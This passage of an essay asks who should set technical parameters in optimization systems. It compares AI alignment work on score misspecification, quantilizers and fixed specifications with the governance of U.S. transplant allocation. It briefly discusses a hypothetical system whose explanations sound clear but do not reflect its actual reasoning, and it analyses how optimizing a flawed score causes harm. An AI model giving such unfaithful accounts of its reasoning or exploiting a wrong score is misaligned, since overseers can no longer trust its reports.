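| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

The agent's score is right in three of the four states. We can see what the one error does with a common model of optimization. All four states start out equally likely, and optimization makes the probability of state $x$ proportional to $e^{k\,g(x)}$, where $k$ measures how powerful the optimization is. Preference training leads to the same formula, with $k$ equal to one divided by the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

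| Power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Average value to people | Average value with the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

More powerful optimization helps when the score is correct, but it could do harm if the score is wrong for even one possible state, and 20 on/off switches have over a million possible states.

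Cross and colleagues also prove two more general results. First, if the world varies continuously, a catastrophic score can pass any test that tolerates some error, however small, because the score can have a very thin spike at the worst point. Second, an agent's score can rise with everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome, because it trades those things off differently than people do. For example, a restaurant agent with a fixed budget might have a score that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such scores, the highest-scoring option is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely. In general, people can end up as badly off as at the worst point on the frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one thing means giving up some of another.

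These theorems prove that a disastrous score can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that the scores in their continuous proof aren't very natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which scores training tends to produce, and theorems about what is possible can't establish that.

Some researchers recommend designs that limit optimization, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options and its score is badly wrong about the one it ranks first. A maximizer always picks that option, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% picks it once in a hundred times on average. The quantilizer also usually passes up the best option when the score is correct, so someone has to decide how much benefit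 to give up for safety.

On this account, separating value judgments from optimization would work if training could rule out every score that leads to an unacceptable outcome, or if optimization were limited enough to make the remaining errors tolerable. In the second case, the specification would have to include the strength of the search.

### Can a fixed specification keep up?

Spizzirri's paper, which first appeared in December 2025, argues that even a specification that is right today will go wrong if nothing can revise it. The argument combines three older ideas:

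- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale, so no formula can rank every outcome correctly.
- A powerful AI system changes the world it acts in, and with it the meaning of the words in its specification.

Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or accurate, and the original training didn't distinguish the two.

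Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies for these problems undermine each other. For example, developers can keep several goals separate instead of putting them on one scale, but the system still has to weigh those goals to choose an action.

Developers can update a specification, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but Spizzirri argues that this only "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system still optimizes for a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes an *open* specification, where the system's values and concepts keep changing as it interacts with people.

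The reply seems stronger than Spizzirri allows. People can notice a new distinction and write it into the next version, as they could with clear and accurate explanations. Spizzirri's argument has more force for a system that can do serious damage before then. An open specification would also make it harder for a committee to know what it was approving, and Spizzirri accepts that it would be at least as hard to check as a fixed one.

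By this standard, value judgments can be separated from optimization choices when a fixed specification keeps its meaning for as long as the system uses it. Spizzirri grants that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. Kidney matching software seems to fit that description, but an AI agent working on its own for weeks may not.

### Do the goals matter more than the method?

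Iason Gabriel's 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* rejects the idea that engineers can build a method for giving AI any set of values and let others choose the values later. Gabriel argues that the technical and moral questions are interrelated, because the method can affect which values engineers are able to build in. Reinforcement learning, for instance, maximizes a total reward. That suits moral theories that add up benefits, but it is less clear how it could respect a right that no amount of benefit may override. Kidney exchanges had a similar problem when their solver could easily give extra weight to highly sensitized patients but could not easily handle a guarantee for them.

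Gabriel also distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In the angry email example, following the instruction means sending the email, while following the user's interests may mean waiting until morning. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. On this view, the separation claim would hold if engineers could implement whatever principles a fair process chose, without their method favouring some principles over others. Methods can improve in this respect over time, as kidney solvers did.

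The word "alignment" can hide a moral disagreement. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment: making AI do its tasks reliably, preventing harm to society, and preventing AI from taking control. Getting a language model to make up fewer false statements looks like a technical improvement, and it serves the first two aims. Someone focused on the third may object that it makes the model more competent without making it safer. Engineers who treat the improvement as neutral have therefore favoured the first two aims over the third without noticing.

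*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) argues that the choice of goals and data matters far more than the details of the optimization algorithm. If that is right, it supports the separation claim, provided that the data count as part of the specification. The claim would then largely hold if developers stated their goals, ranked them for cases of conflict, and collected data that reflected the ranking.

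The evidence for this view is incomplete. Chalkidis surveyed what developers had published about six series of models but did not compare algorithms. The *Value Drifts* experiments did compare them, and the choice of algorithm made a large difference when the data contrasted values but usually little difference otherwise.

The survey also found that developers are far from meeting these conditions. All six series aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but the developers rarely explained which goal should take priority in a conflict. For half of the series, they didn't say who chose the goals. A few early projects told the people who compared answers to put harmlessness first, but these workers generally had a lot of discretion. The early projects that gave figures used about 30 to 40 of these workers, most of them under 35 and highly educated.

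## Who should set the technical parameters

People in transplant medicine have argued for more than sixty years about who should make choices like these. In the early 1960s, the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner could keep people with kidney failure alive on dialysis, but had only four machines. Doctors decided which patients were medically eligible, and a committee of seven laypeople chose among them. According to *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022), the members got some basic instruction in kidney medicine but no guidance on how to choose, and they favoured male breadwinners with children. A public outcry followed, and the committee lasted only a few years.

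American committees now set formulas instead of picking patients. A formula treats similar patients alike, but it can contain more numbers than a committee can easily judge.

### Voting on each number

Until recently, the score that ranked American patients for donated lungs had five main parts. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, lists their shares of the points. Urgency, expected survival after the transplant, and patient access, which mostly means priority for children, each got 25%. Biological traits that make a patient hard to match got 15%, and how efficiently the lungs could reach the patient got 10%.

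Valapour et al. report that OPTN used several rounds of revealed preference analysis to help set such weights. This method infers what people value from choices they have already made, but it can't show whether those values were right. The analysis suggested weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access. The lung committee also wanted to know how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients, so it asked for further tests.

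OPTN (2021) then took public comments for two months before its board met in December. The document for comment, Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, was at least 138 pages long. About nine pages cover the weights and seventeen cover the rating scales, which turn each measurement into points.

A rating scale can matter as much as a weight. Sensitization was worth up to 5 points out of 100. On a straight-line scale, a patient with a CPRA of 80 would get 4 points and one with a CPRA of 98 would get 4.9. On a made-up scale that rises steeply near the top, they might get 1 and 4.5. The gap between them grows from 0.9 points to 3.5, although the committee's weight for sensitization hasn't changed.

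Numbers that look sensible one at a time can also combine badly, so a committee could approve every line of a points table and still be surprised by the ranking. *OK Google* (McElfresh, Schnickel and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from the UNOS kidney exchange. A single transplant worth 425 points beats four transplants worth 100 each. An older table gave 325 points to a 16-year-old who became highly sensitized after losing a first kidney by not following treatment, and 250 to a 30-year-old who had once donated an organ.

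They suggest that patients, doctors and other affected people say which moral principles and patient characteristics matter, and that technicians turn these into several designs. The patients, doctors and others would then either pick a design or revise their principles and try again.

The main drawback of committee approval is delay. McElfresh (2021), in *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making*, notes that changing a kidney exchange's matching algorithm can take months or years of deliberation. McElfresh and others therefore designed an improvement that doesn't change the algorithm. Before the match run, the exchange asks hospitals about a few carefully chosen transplants and removes any they reject from the graph.

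In the four-pair pool, asking about the arrow from pair 3 to pair 4 could reveal that the hospital would refuse that kidney. The software would then choose the swap instead of a loop that was bound to fail. This is a benefit, but the choice of which arrows to ask about also affects who gets a kidney. Slow approval gives engineers a reason to look for improvements that don't need a vote.

A committee also has limited control over what happens after approval. In October 2025, HRSA reported preliminary evidence that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order and that the rise correlated with the new score. The agency now labels the weights above as previous. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to HRSA and OPTN asking them to clarify recent actions on the score.

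### Showing who gains and loses

A committee can judge a number more easily if it sees the effects of changing it. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), the researcher David Robinson describes how this worked between 2004 and 2014, when the United States rewrote its rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves these rules. A separate nonprofit, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulates proposals and publishes the results.

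One early proposal would have given each kidney to the patient who stood to gain the most years of life. In the registry's simulation, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled, while the share going to people over 50 fell by about half.

In 2007, Clive Grawe, a traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, spoke at a public meeting in Dallas. He explained that taking good care of his kidneys had delayed his need for a transplant, and that the rule would penalize him for being older when he needed one. The committees dropped the proposal.

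The next proposal kept each age group's chance of getting a kidney the same but matched most patients with donors of a similar age. The government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). Under the rules adopted in 2014, the best fifth of kidneys go first to the patients likely to live longest, and waiting time largely determines who gets the rest.

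Waiting time for a kidney transplant now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if a hospital adds them to the list much later. This helped people with poor access to healthcare, and the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

The simulation let people without medical training see what they were being asked to accept under the life-years rule. It did not prove the rule wrong, and someone who thinks young people should come first could have welcomed the results. Producing this kind of evidence takes money and a trusted analyst, and the registry publishes hundreds of pages a year.

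These tests can fail if nobody thinks to check the parameter that matters. Robinson found almost no discussion of geography in thousands of pages about the reform. Yet the registry's figures showed that a patient's donation area had the largest effect of any factor that wasn't supposed to matter.

In 2017, Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey could go first to less urgent patients there. Within a week, the network had replaced its fixed zones for lungs with circles around each donor's hospital.

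### Are lay judgments stable enough?

Public participation is harder to defend if people don't have settled views to contribute. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which facts about patients should count, and chose between the two patients in each of three pairs.

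Four of them changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Many liked the idea of weighting each factor, but they could only say which factors mattered more, not by how much. Some thought it mattered whether a patient had children to support but not how many, so a formula that adds points for each child would misrepresent their view.

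McElfresh's dissertation reports a more worrying experiment. Its 369 participants chose between patients with a longer life expectancy and patients with more dependents. Some first read a false assessment saying that they cared more about life expectancy. Participants who read no assessment chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 40% of the time. Those who read the false assessment did so 60% of the time when it was attributed to expert psychologists and 45% of the time when it was attributed to an AI system, though the difference between 45% and 40% could easily be due to chance. False assessments saying that participants cared more about dependents had no clear effect.

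This is good evidence against taking exact weights from a survey, and it shows that whoever briefs a committee can influence it. It's weaker evidence against public participation in general. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants had little time to get familiar with the problem. In the interviews, people sometimes changed their minds because they had thought of new reasons, as a committee would want. Robinson similarly found that the kidney debate helped form people's opinions over ten years, until many could accept a compromise that nobody thought was perfect.

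The public may also be able to supply the kind of judgment that matters most. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the order of patients' weights mattered much more than their exact values, and participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues could often give an order. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, where a selected group studies a question and discusses it at length. These cost more than surveys, and any public process has to reach people who can't easily attend meetings.

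In another study in the dissertation, participants read mathematical rules for fair hiring and answered questions about them. Less educated participants understood the rules less well, and those who understood them least also objected least. A consultation may therefore attract few complaints only because few people understood the proposal.

Specialists are better at choosing some means. FutureMatch's designers thought that people handle means poorly, and they are surely right that no committee can compare millions of cycles. Freedman and colleagues make the related point that the moral decision in kidney exchange is hard to separate from a computation beyond human ability.

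But specialists can mistake a moral choice for a medical one. For years, American rules for allocating kidneys gave priority to patients whose tissue type closely matched the donor's. A perfect match makes a kidney last much longer, but Robinson reports that the evidence for partial matches is far less clear. The priority for close matches also tended to favour recipients of the donor's race, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because most donors were white. Robinson thinks doctors were drawn to the rule partly because it spared them an explicit judgment about who should come first. Many of those who pushed to reduce the role of tissue matching were Black doctors and nurses.

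### Audits and gaming

An auditor checks results after a rule takes effect and usually cannot change the rule. The American registry does this for transplants, and it is separate from the organization that runs the matching, so it has less reason to hide problems. When a formula is public, people with no official role can do some of the same checking. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* does this using the published description of the Transplant Benefit Score.

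Audits can change behaviour in unwanted ways. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson explains that American transplant centres can be shut down if too many of their transplants fail. Some therefore hesitate to list patients who might be unable to drive back for checkups or have nobody to look after them at home. One surgeon said, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". A test of how fairly the software treats patients on the list leaves out those who were never listed.

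Published rules can also help people who know how to use them. When waiting time was counted from listing, a well-connected patient could gain by joining the list early. American law still lets patients register in several regions, which favours anyone who can pay for repeated medical tests and fly at short notice.

Keeping the rules secret would not solve this, because experienced doctors would still learn how they work while ordinary patients would not. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis was a better solution, since few people would begin dialysis just to move up the queue. If disclosure would defeat a rule, as with some fraud checks, an auditor could examine the details and publish only their effects.

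### Recording how developers train AI systems

AI developers rarely have anything like a transplant board, so *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed starting with better records. Designers of reinforcement learning systems would write a Reward Report before deployment, describing what the system is optimizing, what feedback it learns from, and its intended and actual performance. Regulators and affected people could then debate these choices in advance. The idea built on model cards, which describe finished models, and datasheets, which describe training data. A second paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), followed two months later.

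A Reward Report costs much less than a public process, but it leaves every decision with the developer. It can also omit settings that matter, such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, even if it describes the reward model in detail.

The best-known documents that developers publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, are about behaviour. A reader can't learn from them how large that penalty was, when training stopped, or which comparisons engineers filtered out. Google's account of how a training run changed what a model revealed in its reasoning is more useful here because it connects a training choice with an effect.

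In their research on open models, Bhatia and colleagues published their penalties and learning rates along with their results. This fuller disclosure lets readers question whether the algorithms themselves caused the difference in the models' stances.

### A rule for sorting parameters

A board can't vote on every setting, and most settings don't need a vote. A reasonable rule is to put a parameter to a public decision if changing it within its plausible range would change who benefits, and to leave the rest to engineers.

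To apply the rule, engineers vary the parameter $\theta$ across the values that informed people consider reasonable and simulate the results on many past pools. If $p_g(\theta)$ is the average chance that the software selects a member of group $g$, the effect on that group is

$$s_g = \max_\theta\, p_g(\theta) - \min_\theta\, p_g(\theta).$$

The parameter goes to the board if $s_g$ is above an agreed threshold for any group. The threshold has to be larger than the random variation between simulations, or every parameter would go to the board. Engineers should also report the lowest chance any individual has of being selected, because a group's average can hide someone the solver never selects, like the twins who never got into the school.

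Results from earlier sections show how the rule would work:

| Parameter | Plausible range | What changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of exact solver | Any, with a fixed tie-breaking rule | Nobody's chances | Engineers |
| Failure estimate in the four-pair pool | 0.40 to 0.90 | Nothing, since the swap always wins | Engineers |
| Failure estimate in the four-pair pool | 0.25 to 0.40 | Patient 1 is selected, or patients 3 and 4 are | Engineers estimate the rate, and the board decides which error is worse |
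| Cycle cap | Two or three | The same patients gain or lose | The board |
| Extra weight for highly sensitized patients in failure-aware matching | 0 to 3 | Their transplants fall by 15–40% or rise by 6–35%, compared with ordinary matching | The board sets a target, and engineers find the weight |
| Penalty in the medical-question example | 0.25 to 1 | Direct answers range from 86% to 23% | A public process sets a target, and engineers find the penalty |

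The board shouldn't vote on a failure rate, because that is a question of fact. It can decide what the software should do when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, for example by saying whether wrongly passing over patient 1 would be worse than wrongly passing over patients 3 and 4.

Testing one parameter at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. If tests of the four-pair pool start with a cycle cap of two, the software picks the swap regardless of the failure estimate, so the estimate seems not to matter, even though it determines who gets a kidney when the cap is three. Engineers can catch many such cases by changing two parameters at once. With ten parameters and three settings each, testing every combination that differs from the starting point in at most two parameters takes 201 simulations, compared with 59,049 for all combinations.

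If several parameters still need a public decision, a board can compare three or four complete proposals, each with a simulation of who gains and loses, as the kidney committees did. This is easier for members than voting on each parameter separately, and it lets them see the parameters' combined effect.

The rule itself depends on judgments about the plausible range, the groups to compare and the threshold. An engineer who wanted to avoid a vote could choose a narrow range, so an independent auditor should set it. Patients should be able to add groups to the list, since experts overlooked geography for a decade. The board has to agree on the threshold only once, which is much easier than approving every parameter.

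Language models are harder to test this way. An exchange can easily rerun its software on old pools, but each new training setting requires another training run. A developer could test settings on smaller models first. If it can do only a few large runs, it should use them for the settings that most changed the answers users get from the small models. Results from small models may not hold for the large one, since the experiments in *Value Drifts* suggest that an algorithm's effect can depend on the model it starts from.
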